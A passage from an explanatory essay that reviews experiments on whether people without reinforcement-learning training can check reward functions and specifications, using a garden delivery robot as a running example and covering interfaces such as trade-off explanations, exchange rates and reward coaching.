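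The experiment was too small to prove that drawing routes doesn't help. With around 15 people in each group, and individual scores that typically varied by about 15 percentage points, it could easily have missed a real improvement of 10 points. Hurley and colleagues also point out that the benefits of active learning in classrooms often appear over a semester, while their participants had a single session.

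The 45% in the first experiment and the 65% in the second are not comparable, so the difference is not evidence of progress. The first experiment offered three answers and the second two, so guessing alone would score higher in the second. The games and specifications also differed, and the second experiment's specifications were generally longer, with 43 to 97 symbols compared with 17 to 49.

More importantly, the affirmation bias did not clearly reappear in the 2024 experiment, where a specification's validity did not significantly predict whether people judged it correctly. The sample was small, and having to draw a losing route before answering "invalid" may have changed how some people approached the task. Even so, the sceptics' best-known evidence comes mainly from one experiment, and the most similar later one did not confirm it.

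The sceptics' case doesn't depend on the bias, though. Suppose people correctly judge 65% of sound specifications and 65% of flawed ones. Among the specifications they approve, the fault rate falls from 10% to 5.6%. This is better than the imaginary reviewer's result, but more than half of the original risk remains, and people would reject 35% of the sound specifications.

These scores also leave out eight people who gave up. The researchers identified them partly by how little time they had spent on each question. On an ordinary approval form, their signatures would look the same as everyone else's.

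Some participants found a sensible way to check. One described imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If the rules gave it no way to do so, the participant then checked whether it could still fail to reach the goal in time. This is the right kind of search because it starts from a failure and checks whether the rules permit it. But only six participants mentioned both getting caught and never arriving in their comments.

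### Do these results carry over to reward functions?

A temporal-logic specification and a reward function both describe behaviour indirectly, so a person has to work out from something short what an agent might do across many situations. If anything, this is harder with a reward function. Someone can check whether a route obeys a set of rules by looking at that route alone, but whether the delivery robot takes a route depends on every other route it could take.

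Participants in both experiments also had an unusually clear goal, because the researchers told them that the agent had to win. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people have trouble checking such a simple goal, vaguer ones, such as completing a task safely, are likely to be harder to check. The gardener, for example, may not have decided how much delay a bed of tulips is worth until someone asks her.

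But there are good reasons to expect better results with some reward functions. Three weights with familiar names are much easier to understand than dozens of symbols with nested time limits. The gardener can sometimes object to a weight without predicting any behaviour, because −0.3 for flowers looks absurd to someone who has spent a year growing them. No participant had such a personal stake in the blue team's rules.

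Reward functions also leave a person less to consider. A specification allows every plan that obeys it, so one bad plan among thousands makes it unsafe. An agent with a reward function aims for the best plan, and a computer can often calculate and display that plan for a given park. The gardener would still have to look at enough parks and situations, but not at every route through each one. The participants in these experiments had no behaviour to watch except the routes they drew themselves.

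Siu and colleagues decline to apply their results directly to checking real robots. They note that real users would usually know more about the system and might face serious consequences for a mistake, such as losing a job. Either difference could change how willing people are to say no. Users could also be less willing to say no if they have seen the robot work well for months and expect it to continue.

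Neither experiment involved a fidelity check. Participants could assume that the agent would follow the specification they were given, and had only to judge whether it would win. The results are therefore most relevant to a gardener who validates a reward function from a written description alone, and less relevant to one who also watches the robot. They do not show whether either gardener would notice a false description.

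### People who could reject a bad plan

The best evidence against the sceptics comes from a task much closer to the gardener's. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) asked people to judge the plans of a robot that delivers packages inside a building. The robot plans with a Markov decision process and weighs travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas.

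Each participant received a set of prices to use as their own preferences, such as a dollar for each second of travel. They saw a map and the robot's plan, with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and decided whether it was the best available plan at those prices. In half the scenarios it was. In the rest, the robot had planned with different, randomly chosen prices. Participants didn't know which kind of scenario they had, so they had an opportunity to reject a plan that came from the wrong objective.

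Half the participants also saw what the robot had given up. For each concern, the program looked for a good alternative plan that did better on that concern than the robot's own, by solving the planning problem again with an added limit, for example on the expected number of collisions. The explanations by Sukkerd and colleagues then described what the alternative would improve and worsen, and stated that the robot had not considered the tradeoff worthwhile.

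For the delivery robot in the park, such an explanation might read: "A route around the flower bed would take four more steps. Avoiding the flowers is not worth the extra steps." Suppose the gardener would accept six extra steps to save a square of flowers. She would then count the robot's four-step route as ten steps, because it crosses one square of flowers, and the route around them as eight. She can reject the plan without knowing any of the robot's weights or searching for a better route herself.

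The study collected 297 judgments from 99 people. The odds of a correct judgment were 3.8 times as high with the explanations as without them (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). When the robot's preferences differed from the participant's, the odds were 0.36 times as high as when they matched.

Odds are easy to misread as probabilities, so it helps to convert them. For a typical participant and a typical question, the statistical model in the study implies the following rates. The last column applies the approval calculation to a set of plans in which 10% are bad:

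| What participants saw | Good plans approved | Bad plans rejected | Bad plans among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan and its expected results | 68% | 44% | 8.5% |
| The same, with trade-off explanations | 89% | 75% | 3.1% |

Without explanations, these people were even less useful as a safeguard than the imaginary reviewer. They approved 68% of good plans and 56% of bad ones, so their approval barely distinguished between the two. With explanations, their approval cut the share of bad plans by more than two thirds, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that lay approval can never count as evidence.

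The study by Sukkerd and colleagues still gives sceptics some support. People were worse at recognising a bad plan than a good one, as in the 2023 temporal-logic study, and they were no less confident when the robot's preferences conflicted with their own. Explanations also raised people's overall confidence by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Sukkerd and colleagues conclude that people are especially likely to misjudge a misaligned agent when they have no explanation.

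The participants were also experienced Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rather than a random sample of the public. They had each completed more than 50,000 tasks and passed a test on applying the prices. The researchers excluded another seven people who gave invalid answers to questions about the total cost of a plan or to an easy extra problem. The remaining participants may have had no training in reinforcement learning, but they were used to following instructions and had shown that they could do the arithmetic.

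The computer arguably did the harder part, because it found the alternatives and the participant only had to judge how good each one was. I think this division of work makes sense, since a computer is good at searching for routes and the gardener knows how much the flowers matter. But the result then depends on the search. If the program overlooks the better route, or predicts the wrong number of collisions, the person may have no way to discover the mistake.

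The participants also judged one plan at a time, and a plan can be right even when the reward function is wrong. For example, the gardener could correctly approve the robot's route on the delivery with the eight-step detour and still miss the typing error.

There is other evidence that people can apply a short set of rules when someone else has set up the problem. For example, participants in Narayanan and colleagues' decision-tree study were highly accurate. But each question in that study had a single situation and a single answer. Many of Siu and colleagues' participants failed because they had trouble judging what would happen across all the plans that a set of rules allows.

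### The experiment that is missing

A direct test would give people without reinforcement-learning training both true and false explanations of a reward function and count how many false ones they rejected. Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no such experiment, although one may exist in a journal or under another name. For now, the argument about fidelity checks relies on evidence from related tasks.

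The Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues is the closest of these, because it used real reward functions and had objectively correct answers. One agent lost points for staying alive, so it did best by dying as quickly as possible. A designer who meant to reward survival but typed a minus sign by mistake would get this agent.

This agent was trying to lose. With the most effective explanation, a video of similar decisions, people identified that goal in 45 of 100 answers. In 21 they thought it was trying to survive, and in 28 that it was hunting for energy pills and ghosts. So in about half of the answers, people attributed a sensible but wrong goal to the agent.

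People who read a written description of the agent's next action favored sensible goals even more. Across all four agents, they chose survival 144 times and losing a life 86 times, although the two goals were correct equally often. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe that an agent was trying to survive or eat dots. With these descriptions, people's accuracy fell as their confidence rose. People shown a third kind of explanation, an image marking what most influenced the agent's next action, answered correctly 22.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

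These results support the sceptics, but they do not measure how often people catch a false explanation. Participants had to choose among four goals, which is harder than judging one claim. However, nobody tried to mislead them. Someone who has just read "this agent earns points for staying alive" might see what she expects in the same video.

Other recent experiments use wrong examples or explanations of rewards without testing whether people can detect an error. *Robots That Know What to Ask* measured whether explanations helped people give a robot arm better demonstrations. Participants corrected the reward function the arm was learning, but were not asked whether an explanation of it was true.

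Narayan (2025) came closer in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, where 39 participants learned to predict the behaviour of two simulated robots. One robot delivered a package on a small grid, where mud carried a penalty and recharge stations a reward. Twelve participants practised on wrong routes, which Narayan chose from common mistakes in an earlier study. A typical wrong route cut through the mud, as the best route would if the penalty for mud were smaller than the penalty for two extra moves.

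Wrong routes of this kind would suit a detection test well, because people had already found them plausible. But participants knew from the instructions that each route was wrong, and their task was to explain the error and correct it. This practice did not significantly change how well they later predicted the robots' behaviour. The experiment did not test whether they would have noticed the errors themselves, which it could have done by mixing right and wrong routes without labels.

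## Whether missing reinforcement-learning training is the main obstacle

Most of the people who missed faults in these experiments had no training in reinforcement learning, which may explain why they missed them. If lack of training were the main obstacle, specialists should do well at similar tasks, and a short lesson should help other people perform closer to the specialists' level.

The three views disagree about whether missing training is the main obstacle. Someone who wants to show the gardener the reward table could add a lesson on returns and discounting, then expect her to read the table properly. Someone who prefers to show her the robot's behaviour thinks she doesn't need the lesson. If specialists miss the same faults, the sceptics' argument also applies to engineers, whose approval would be weak evidence too.

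### Four kinds of background

"Background" can mean at least four kinds of knowledge, and the gardener could go wrong if she lacks any of them. If she tests a flower penalty of 5 on paper without discounting, she lacks a concept from reinforcement learning. If she approves a penalty of 3 without seeing that the robot will cross the flowers to save four steps, she lacks practice with numbers and logic. The third kind is domain knowledge, such as how much delay a bed of tulips is worth and whether the gate is locked. The fourth is practice in looking for faults. People without it try a few routes and stop when those look fine, instead of asking which park layout would make the robot misbehave.

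People often have one of the four kinds of expertise without the others. A software tester may be very good at finding faults but never have heard of a discount factor. A doctoral student who knows exactly what discounting does may not know what gardeners object to. Studies usually sort people by only one of the four, and not always the same one.

### Specialists who write reward functions

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people with reinforcement-learning training write a reward function. An agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The aim is to spend as little time hungry as possible. Participants had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

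| State | A simple correct reward | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The best policy under these reward values is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the participant's ranking of the states from worst to best sounds sensible.

By rough arithmetic, an agent earns more per step by staying at the water than by going for food. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that keeps drinking earns 0.3 points on most steps, and averages at least 0.17 even if it loses a point whenever it gets thirsty. On a lucky trip to the food, it walks nine steps without getting thirsty (2.7 points), eats for about ten steps (10 points) and walks back thirsty (−9 points). That comes to 3.7 points over 28 steps, or 0.13 a step. On most trips, it would get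 thirsty before it reached the food.

When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 participants had a reward function that led to the right behaviour, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. Most participants (83%) judged how good each state was by itself, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty reward functions.

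Knowing that rewards accumulate didn't always prevent mistakes. One participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water and never look for food. Yet the same participant's reward function gave that state a reward of 0.5, and when the food was far away, the agent did what the participant had warned about.

Participants wrote reward functions, but they also did some checking. They had an hour, had to train at least three agents, and could revise their numbers before submitting. The 16 of 30 who submitted a reward function that fails in at least one layout therefore accepted it after a chance to test it. Some participants were specialists only in a loose sense, since passing a class that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify, and seven were undergraduates. Participants could also win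 a bonus for how well their agent performed, which gave them some reason to keep whatever seemed to train well.

Trial and error of this kind is normal practice. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had used it to design their latest reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams that described how they designed rewards for self-driving cars had also used trial and error.

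Checking a reward function by trial and error can mislead even specialists, because an agent may behave badly due to either the reward function or the learning algorithm. Of 22 participants whose reward functions worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried and discarded one that did far better than their final choice with at least one standard algorithm. In one case the discarded function scored 138,092 and the chosen one 1,031.

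### Specialists who choose between reward functions

Muslimani and colleagues (2025) set a task much closer to checking. They gave 11 practitioners two finished reward functions for the hungry and thirsty agent and asked which better matched a domain expert's preferences. Participants could consult a ranking of 12 recorded runs, with videos. An answer was correct if agents trained on the chosen function performed better than agents trained on the other.

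With no other help, participants were right 65% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Six of the 11 did no better than chance, and three made no mistakes. The experimenters had picked difficult pairs, including functions that differed in scale and functions that ranked states by their immediate reward, so the average might be higher on ordinary pairs. Still, the participants were reinforcement-learning researchers, and each function had only four numbers.

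Participants did much better, at 93%, when they also saw a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It compares a person's ranking of some courses of action with the ranking that the reward function implies. If P pairs are in the same order in both rankings, Q pairs are in the opposite order and there are no ties, the score is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

which runs from −1 to 1. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with a car that earns 10 for a safe journey, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above a parked car. Most people would put the parked car first. Among the four options (safe, parked, crashed and usually safe) there are six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five of them, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

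The score counts disagreements, not how serious they are. A reward function that swapped two almost equally good routes would also get 0.67. Because participants could just pick the function with the higher score, the 93% is better evidence that the metric is useful than that participants understood the rewards.

In a later experiment, reported in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or doctorate, to write a reward function by setting eight weights for a simulated spacecraft landing on a pad. Everyone could see 15 pairs of recorded landings, the return their weights gave each landing, and which landing in each pair the expert preferred. Six people also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on those six people's final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for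 agents trained on the other five people's weights.

The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. The 20% has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which would result if one person's reward function always worked and the other four never did. Participants changed their weights more than 40 times on average, with or without the score.

### Specialists who watch the behaviour

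*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes the reward function and revises it after seeing the results. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained agents and rated whether each had done its task. The correlation between their ratings and the benchmark's own scores was 0.78 for robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button, 0.36 for robots that assist a patient, and 0.26 for humanoid robots.

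One reason is that a video leaves out quantities that matter. A robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force at one point, enough to cause severe pain. Viewers can't see that force in a video, even if they are trained in reinforcement learning.

There were only two raters, and some of the disagreement may come from the benchmark. Nine trained humanoids earned at least three quarters of the available reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted robot could earn a similar reward by hopping backwards. Someone without reinforcement-learning training would probably have noticed that as easily as the researchers did.

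### Specialists who read and write logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the work in *Little Tricky Logic* after a research talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic, a close relative of the logic in the capture-the-flag experiment. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed the mistake, though some of the audience knew the logic.

The researchers then ran four rounds of tests. The first, with 90 students, helped them find good questions. In the other three, people translated formulas into English, which is a reading task, and English into formulas, which is a writing task. These are the proportions of wrong answers:

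| Task | 57 students, 2021 | 29 researchers, 2021 | 11 students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a formula | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Writing a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Students and researchers shared several misconceptions, even though all the researchers had used or studied the logic before and most worked in formal methods. The most common mistake when writing in the logic was leaving out "always". For example, when asked to write that once one light comes on, a second must stay on forever, people wrote that the second must be on whenever the first is.

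But the researchers made about a third fewer mistakes than the students in reading and two fifths fewer in writing. The comparison is rough, because each researcher answered nine questions drawn at random from the students' 19, with some wording improved. Still, experience probably makes some difference.

### The case for training

Specialists know to ask about discounting, loops and shaping, but a gardener who has never heard of these ideas is unlikely to think of them while reading a table. Greenman and colleagues found reductions in error that suggest experience can help with related tasks. Familiarity with formal methods also predicted accuracy in the 2023 temporal-logic study, though it accounted for only about 8% of the variation in people's ranks.

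Brief training may not be enough. Siu and colleagues describe research by Vinter and others on computer scientists who knew the specification language Z. Years of experience best predicted accurate interpretation, while short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. Greenman and colleagues' 2021 students had attended four lectures on temporal logic and completed a lab session and two assignments, but still got almost half of the writing questions wrong.

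Specialists also don't always act on what they know. Only one of the ten papers examined in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, conditions for ending a run and length of a time step. A reviewer of the other nine would have had to ask the researchers for the missing details.

People may need very little teaching to understand reward functions for simple tasks. For *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) recruited 30 people online, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. A short video showed them how an agent collects points, for example 50 for ending the task while holding a suitcase. Half of them then saw reward functions for a robot moving luggage, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car and, for each one, picked the matching video from three options. They were right 91% of the time, compared with 33%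 expected from guessing.

The other half watched a behaviour and wrote a reward function for it, and only 47% of their answers were correct. In two follow-ups, one with clearer videos and one with a simpler way of assigning points, 67% were correct. So non-specialists can use a reward function to predict behaviour after minutes of instruction, at least where nothing happens by chance and the agent can't get stuck in a loop. Training in reinforcement learning matters least under those conditions.

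### The case for domain knowledge

In the car example, the reward function ranks a car that crashes one time in ten above a car that stays parked. An engineer could calculate both returns correctly and see nothing wrong. Any driver would object to the ranking, even without knowing how the returns were calculated.

The same could happen with the robot that scratched the patient's arm. A nurse reading the list of features might ask what limits the force, because she has handled fragile skin. An engineer might approve the code after checking that every term does what its comment describes. This is a plausible argument for asking nurses, but the experiments with practitioners don't test it. In Muslimani and colleagues' 2025 study, the "domain expert" was a ranking generated from the task's own score, and in the 2026 study it was one of the researchers. Both studies tested whether a specialist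 could follow somebody else's preferences, not whether a person with such preferences would catch a mistake the specialist missed.

Some practitioners in the 2025 study found their lack of domain knowledge a problem. When they had only the reward functions, several complained that they had to rely on intuition or become experts in the task themselves.

Domain knowledge doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors either. The education experts in *EduPanel* let more than half of the planted errors pass. They may have lacked practice in looking for faults, or been unwilling to contradict the system. Greenman and colleagues suspect a similar problem behind a common error in their study. People read a rule about what a red light does after it comes on and concluded that the light blinks forever, although the rule also allows a light that never comes on. The researchers think that asking people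 for one sequence that breaks the rule might have prevented the mistake. Hurley and colleagues' route-drawing exercise brought no clear improvement, which is a reason to doubt that this would help.

### Specialists and non-specialists compared

Booth and colleagues' specialists wrote reward functions that worked in every layout 47% of the time, and Rani and colleagues' non-specialists wrote correct ones 47% of the time. The match is a coincidence, because the tasks were different. The specialists' agent faced random thirst and could profit from standing still forever, while the non-specialists had to reproduce one behaviour in a world without randomness. The gap between the non-specialists' 91% and the practitioners' 65% doesn't show that training does harm either, because the non-specialists only had to recognise the behaviour that follows from one reward function, which is easier than the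 practitioners' task of choosing between two functions that the researchers had selected to be confusing.

Studies that show the same explanations of a reinforcement-learning agent to people with and without reinforcement-learning training have mostly measured opinions. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022), non-experts rated technical explanations 1.4 on average, while experts rated them 7.4. The gap was smaller for explanations based on probabilities, which non-experts rated 7.3 and experts 8.6. Non-specialists clearly dislike technical wording. But ratings did not predict accuracy well in Towers and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man study, so we can't tell from them who would catch a fault.

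An AI background may also give people their own habits for interpreting explanations. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a robot that displayed its Q-values as an explanation, without telling viewers what the numbers were or which actions they belonged to. People with and without an AI background applied different rules of thumb to the numbers, and either kind could mislead them, because Q-values don't give the reason for a decision.

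A search found no study that gave specialists and non-specialists the same reward-checking task, so nobody can put a figure on how much of the gardener's difficulty comes from missing training. But the existing evidence makes it unlikely that missing training is the main obstacle. People with training often judge states one at a time and overlook how rewards add up, and Booth and colleagues point out that earlier research found the same short-sightedness in non-experts teaching an agent. Both groups also accept reward functions that work in the cases they happened to look at. Training probably reduces errors, especially where discounting, chance or loops decide what the agent does, but more than half of the trained people in Booth and colleagues' study still submitted a reward function that failed when the food was far from the water.

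## Interfaces and procedures that might let non-specialists find errors

If a course in reinforcement learning is unlikely to make the head gardener a reliable checker, a designer can change her task instead. A computer can do the arithmetic and searching, leaving her to judge what the flowers are worth. Several research groups have designed interfaces that divide the work roughly this way, but they have tested only some of these with people, and mostly for purposes other than catching errors.

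### Exchange rates in familiar units

The gardener has difficulty with a flower penalty of 3 partly because she doesn't know what a point is worth. Knox and colleagues avoided this problem in their delivery-van study by converting points to dollars. After some practice, people compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives and answered questions about the task.

Of the 143 people, 65% still failed at least one of the researchers' two checks of understanding. Fifty-eight scored below the pass mark of 4.5 out of 7, and another 35 passed but at least once preferred a drive that hit a sheep to one that didn't.

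These figures may overstate the difficulty. Some online workers may have been inattentive rather than confused, and one careless click was enough to disqualify someone. Some questions were about the rules of the game, such as what happens when the van drives into a house. No one was taught the task with plain points instead of dollars, so we can't tell from the study whether using dollars helped.

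Two of the questions come close to testing what a reviewer needs to understand. Participants had to say whether it is ever a good idea to drive on brick or into a roadblock, both of which reduce the reward. The right answer to both is yes, in certain circumstances. Anyone who answered no had mistaken a penalty for a prohibition, as the gardener did when she thought a penalty of 3 would keep the robot off the flowers.

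An exchange rate makes that mistake harder, because it states the penalty in terms of something else the gardener cares about. Suppose each step takes the delivery robot ten seconds. Ignoring discounting, its weights then amount to this: "The robot will drive over a square of tulips to save more than 30 seconds." A program that generated this sentence from the code with the typing error would write 3 seconds instead of 30. The gardener can object to either version without knowing what a point is.

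*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* applies the same idea to outcomes that depend on chance. Take the car that earns 10 for a safe journey, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Its indifference point is the proportion p of safe journeys at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 5/6

If a safe journey earns 10 and a crash loses 50, five safe journeys make up for one crash. Driving then has a higher expected reward than not driving for any car that crashes on fewer than one journey in six. Passengers would reject that crash rate, even though a penalty of 50 may look severe in a table. To lower the threshold to one crash in 10,000 journeys, the designer would have to raise the penalty to 99,990.

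That paper examines published reward functions and doesn't test the idea on users. The closest evidence from users is Sukkerd and colleagues' study of trade-off explanations, which covered single plans rather than whole reward functions.

Exchange rates also have limitations. With discounting, the number of seconds a flower square is worth depends on when the robot reaches it. A function with eight weights has seven independent rates, and grouping features to shorten the list can hide an incorrect rate. If the function has no entry for picnic blankets, none of the rates will cover them.

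### Tests in place of reading

The gardener could also skip the explanation and test the robot. The gardener decides the right answers in advance, and the robot has to match them. *Value Alignment Verification* works out how short such a test can be.

Suppose each question offers the robot a four-step route across one flower square and a longer route around it. Let c be the cost of a step and p the flower penalty. The gardener's answers limit the weights that an acceptable robot can have:

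| Length of the detour | Her answer | What the robot's weights must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | Go around | p is more than 2c |
| 8 steps | Cross | p is less than 4c |
| 10 steps | Cross | p is less than 6c |
| 12 steps | Cross | p is less than 8c |

The first two questions are enough for this set of routes, because any robot that passes the second will also pass the last two. A robot with a step penalty of 1 and a flower penalty of 3 passes, and the robot with the typing error fails the first question. With more features, each preference for one route over another still limits the weights, and a program removes the limits that follow from the rest.

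The exact version of this test assumes an idealised person who answers from a complete reward function. A real gardener might answer inconsistently, or realise halfway through that she had never thought about eight-step detours. But her mistakes wouldn't come from simply agreeing with the robot, because she hasn't seen what it would do.

In 2023, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, objected that value alignment verification can detect a bad reward function but can't repair it. They also argued that it can check only the kinds of situation that came up in training. Their own method, REVEALE, starts with a reward function that an agent has learned from ranked examples of behaviour and then goes through these steps:

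1. A tester picks some situations from the examples, or lets the program pick them at random.
2. For each situation, the program displays the reward and a score for how much each feature contributed to it.
3. The tester approves or rejects this explanation.
4. After a rejection, the program displays the explanation that a different reward function would give, and the tester chooses the better of the two. (A tester who can supply the correct scores may do that instead.)
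5. The program updates the reward function and starts again, until every explanation passes.

Mahmud and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car. In the examples the car learns from, the driver always stops for a person walking dogs, and no dog appears alone. The car might learn to stop for people and dogs together, for either one, or for any object at all, including a plastic bag. All of these rules fit the examples, but a car that learned the first one might not stop for a stray dog.

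The tester asks about the familiar scene of a person with dogs and sees that the dogs contributed almost nothing to the reward, without having to think of the stray dog. This helps her find errors in the rare situations that demonstrations tend to miss.

She does have to notice that a low score for "dogs" is a problem, though. When she approves an explanation, the program treats it as exactly right. In the version for linear rewards, it then gives zero probability to every reward function that would have produced a different explanation, possibly including the correct one. If affirmation bias led a tester to approve a wrong explanation, the error would be permanent.

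The type of score also matters. The gradient measures how much the reward changes when a feature changes slightly. For a linear reward, the gradient is the list of weights, so the tester would again be reading the table. A saliency map drops the plus and minus signs, so a robot that earns 3 for crossing flowers and one that loses 3 would get the same score for flowers. The tester could tell them apart only from the total reward.

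Mahmud and colleagues report good results in five domains, but they define the tester as any "entity" that can reason about rewards, and they assume that its feedback is accurate. Their results depend on a skill that the experiments on temporal logic suggest many people lack. In the workshop version of the paper, *REVEALE*, the person who demonstrated the behaviour does the testing and may decline to give feedback after rejecting an explanation. That option seems sensible for someone who can tell that an explanation is wrong but not which alternative is better.

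### Naming the doubtful feature

Someone who watches a robot misbehave may know that something is wrong without knowing which part of the reward function is causing it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot narrows this down. A person teaches it to carry a mug of coffee by guiding its arm by hand. The person wants the mug upright, close to the table, away from a laptop and away from people, but may not attend to all four at once.

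The program measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If the mug is always upright, the person was probably paying attention to its orientation. If the distance to the laptop is different every time, the person either doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on something else. To decide how much variation is a lot, the program compares it with simulated demonstrations for which the features that mattered are known. The robot then outputs a message such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and prompts the person for more demonstrations.

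Twelve people tried this with a real arm. They had moderate experience with robots, and the researchers told them all four aims beforehand. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the arm carry out what it had learned so far, and after hearing which feature was in doubt. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward function, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and best movements in a test set:

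| What people got first | Average change |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| The arm's current behaviour | −0.016 |
| The name of the doubtful feature | +0.021 |

The improvement was statistically significant but small. People who heard the name of the feature nearly always reported concentrating on it. People who watched the arm were often concentrating on the wrong feature, even though they knew all four aims and the researchers had told them that the robot was bad at the task. This is direct evidence that people can watch a fault without learning what caused it.

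Much of the gain came from how the program used the demonstrations. After naming the laptop, it learned about that feature mainly from the new demonstrations and about the other features from the old ones, on the assumption that people were now attending to the laptop. Without this weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation made the reward function worse by 0.017, much like those in the other conditions. When the program applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. But in practice the weighting would not be justified without an explanation, because there would be no way to know which feature people were attending to.

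*Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up from October 2026, replaced the extra demonstrations with simpler comparisons. Twelve people watched pairs of simulated movements and chose the one they preferred, answering ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions. In two conditions, the program first discarded what it had learned about the neglected feature, so that it wouldn't have to use questions to correct bad conclusions. In two, it named the feature before asking, and one condition included both changes. Each change significantly improved the learned reward function, and the two together improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer, and people reported a lower workload.

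One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others. Simulations by the same researchers suggest this is a real weakness. When only one feature needed attention, naming it helped at first, but the learned reward function got worse as the questions went on. The simulated users judged only the named feature, so their answers contained no information about how to balance it against the others. A gardener focused on the flowers will say that going around them is better, but the designer also needs to know how long a detour she would accept.

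In both studies, the researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature. Nobody tested what people do when it names the wrong one, but most would probably follow the instruction. The October simulations included wrong diagnoses. When the program misidentified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started from a worse position.

The method also needs demonstrations to analyse. It could not find a typing error in a hand-written reward function, because nobody demonstrated anything.

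### Correcting the person's picture of the reward

The gardener may also object to a good robot because she has forgotten part of its reward function. *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) describes a way for a robot to work out what a person is missing. For every combination of reward components the person might know about, the program calculates how someone with that knowledge would behave, then picks the combination that best fits the person's behaviour. It then tells the person about the single missing component that would improve their behaviour most.

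For example, the gardener might predict that the robot will go around the flowers on the delivery with the eight-step detour. These are the returns that she could have in mind:

| What she knows about | Through the flowers | Around the flowers | Her prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries, steps and flowers | 3 | 2 | Through |
| Deliveries and steps | 6 | 2 | Through |
| Deliveries and flowers | 7 | 10 | Around |

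Her prediction is consistent with having forgotten the penalty for each step, so the program would remind her only of that penalty instead of showing her a full table.

Tabrez and colleagues tested this with 26 people, all from science and engineering backgrounds. Each played a version of sudoku with a robot, filling a board with coloured blocks. They could not repeat a colour in a row or put two blocks of the same colour next to each other. The robot interrupted when someone was about to make a move that would lead to failure. It gave one group only that warning, and also told the other group which rule the move would eventually break.

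Eight of the ten people who got only a warning went on to ruin the game, compared with two of the ten who also got the reason for it. The other participants made no move that called for a warning. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and the groups were small, but participants' comments support the result. Several who got only the warning said they disbelieved the robot because the move looked fine to them.

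A specific reason can change what people do, but whether that helps with verification depends on whether the person or the robot is right. The robot in the game knew every solution, so people were right to give in. One participant recalled that the robot had objected to a correct move, and added, "I was able to trust him easily when he gave the reasons."

This is dangerous if the reward function itself needs checking. In the earlier example of the typing error and the delivery with the six-step detour, the gardener believes that the flower penalty is 3 and correctly works out that the robot should go around. But the code has 0.3, so the robot goes through the flowers. Her surprise is the best evidence anyone has of the error. A coaching program would treat the code as correct, look for something she had forgotten, and dismiss her objection on the grounds that she didn't know about the cost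 of steps.

A designer could reduce this risk by asking her whether she already knew the missing fact. If she knew that each step loses a point, the disagreement should go to an engineer. Another limit is that the method considers only rewards that a person has overlooked, so it misses any she has imagined, such as the concern for safety that some of Hilpert and colleagues' observers saw in an agent that had none. The number of combinations also doubles with each added component, so 20 components give more than a million.

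### Training through the interface

When someone says that she prefers one video to another, she could mean at least two things. Suppose the gardener watches the first four steps of each route on the delivery with the six-step detour:

| Clip | Reward in the clip | Best return still available | Total | Shortfall from the best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the flowers | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Around the flowers | −4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

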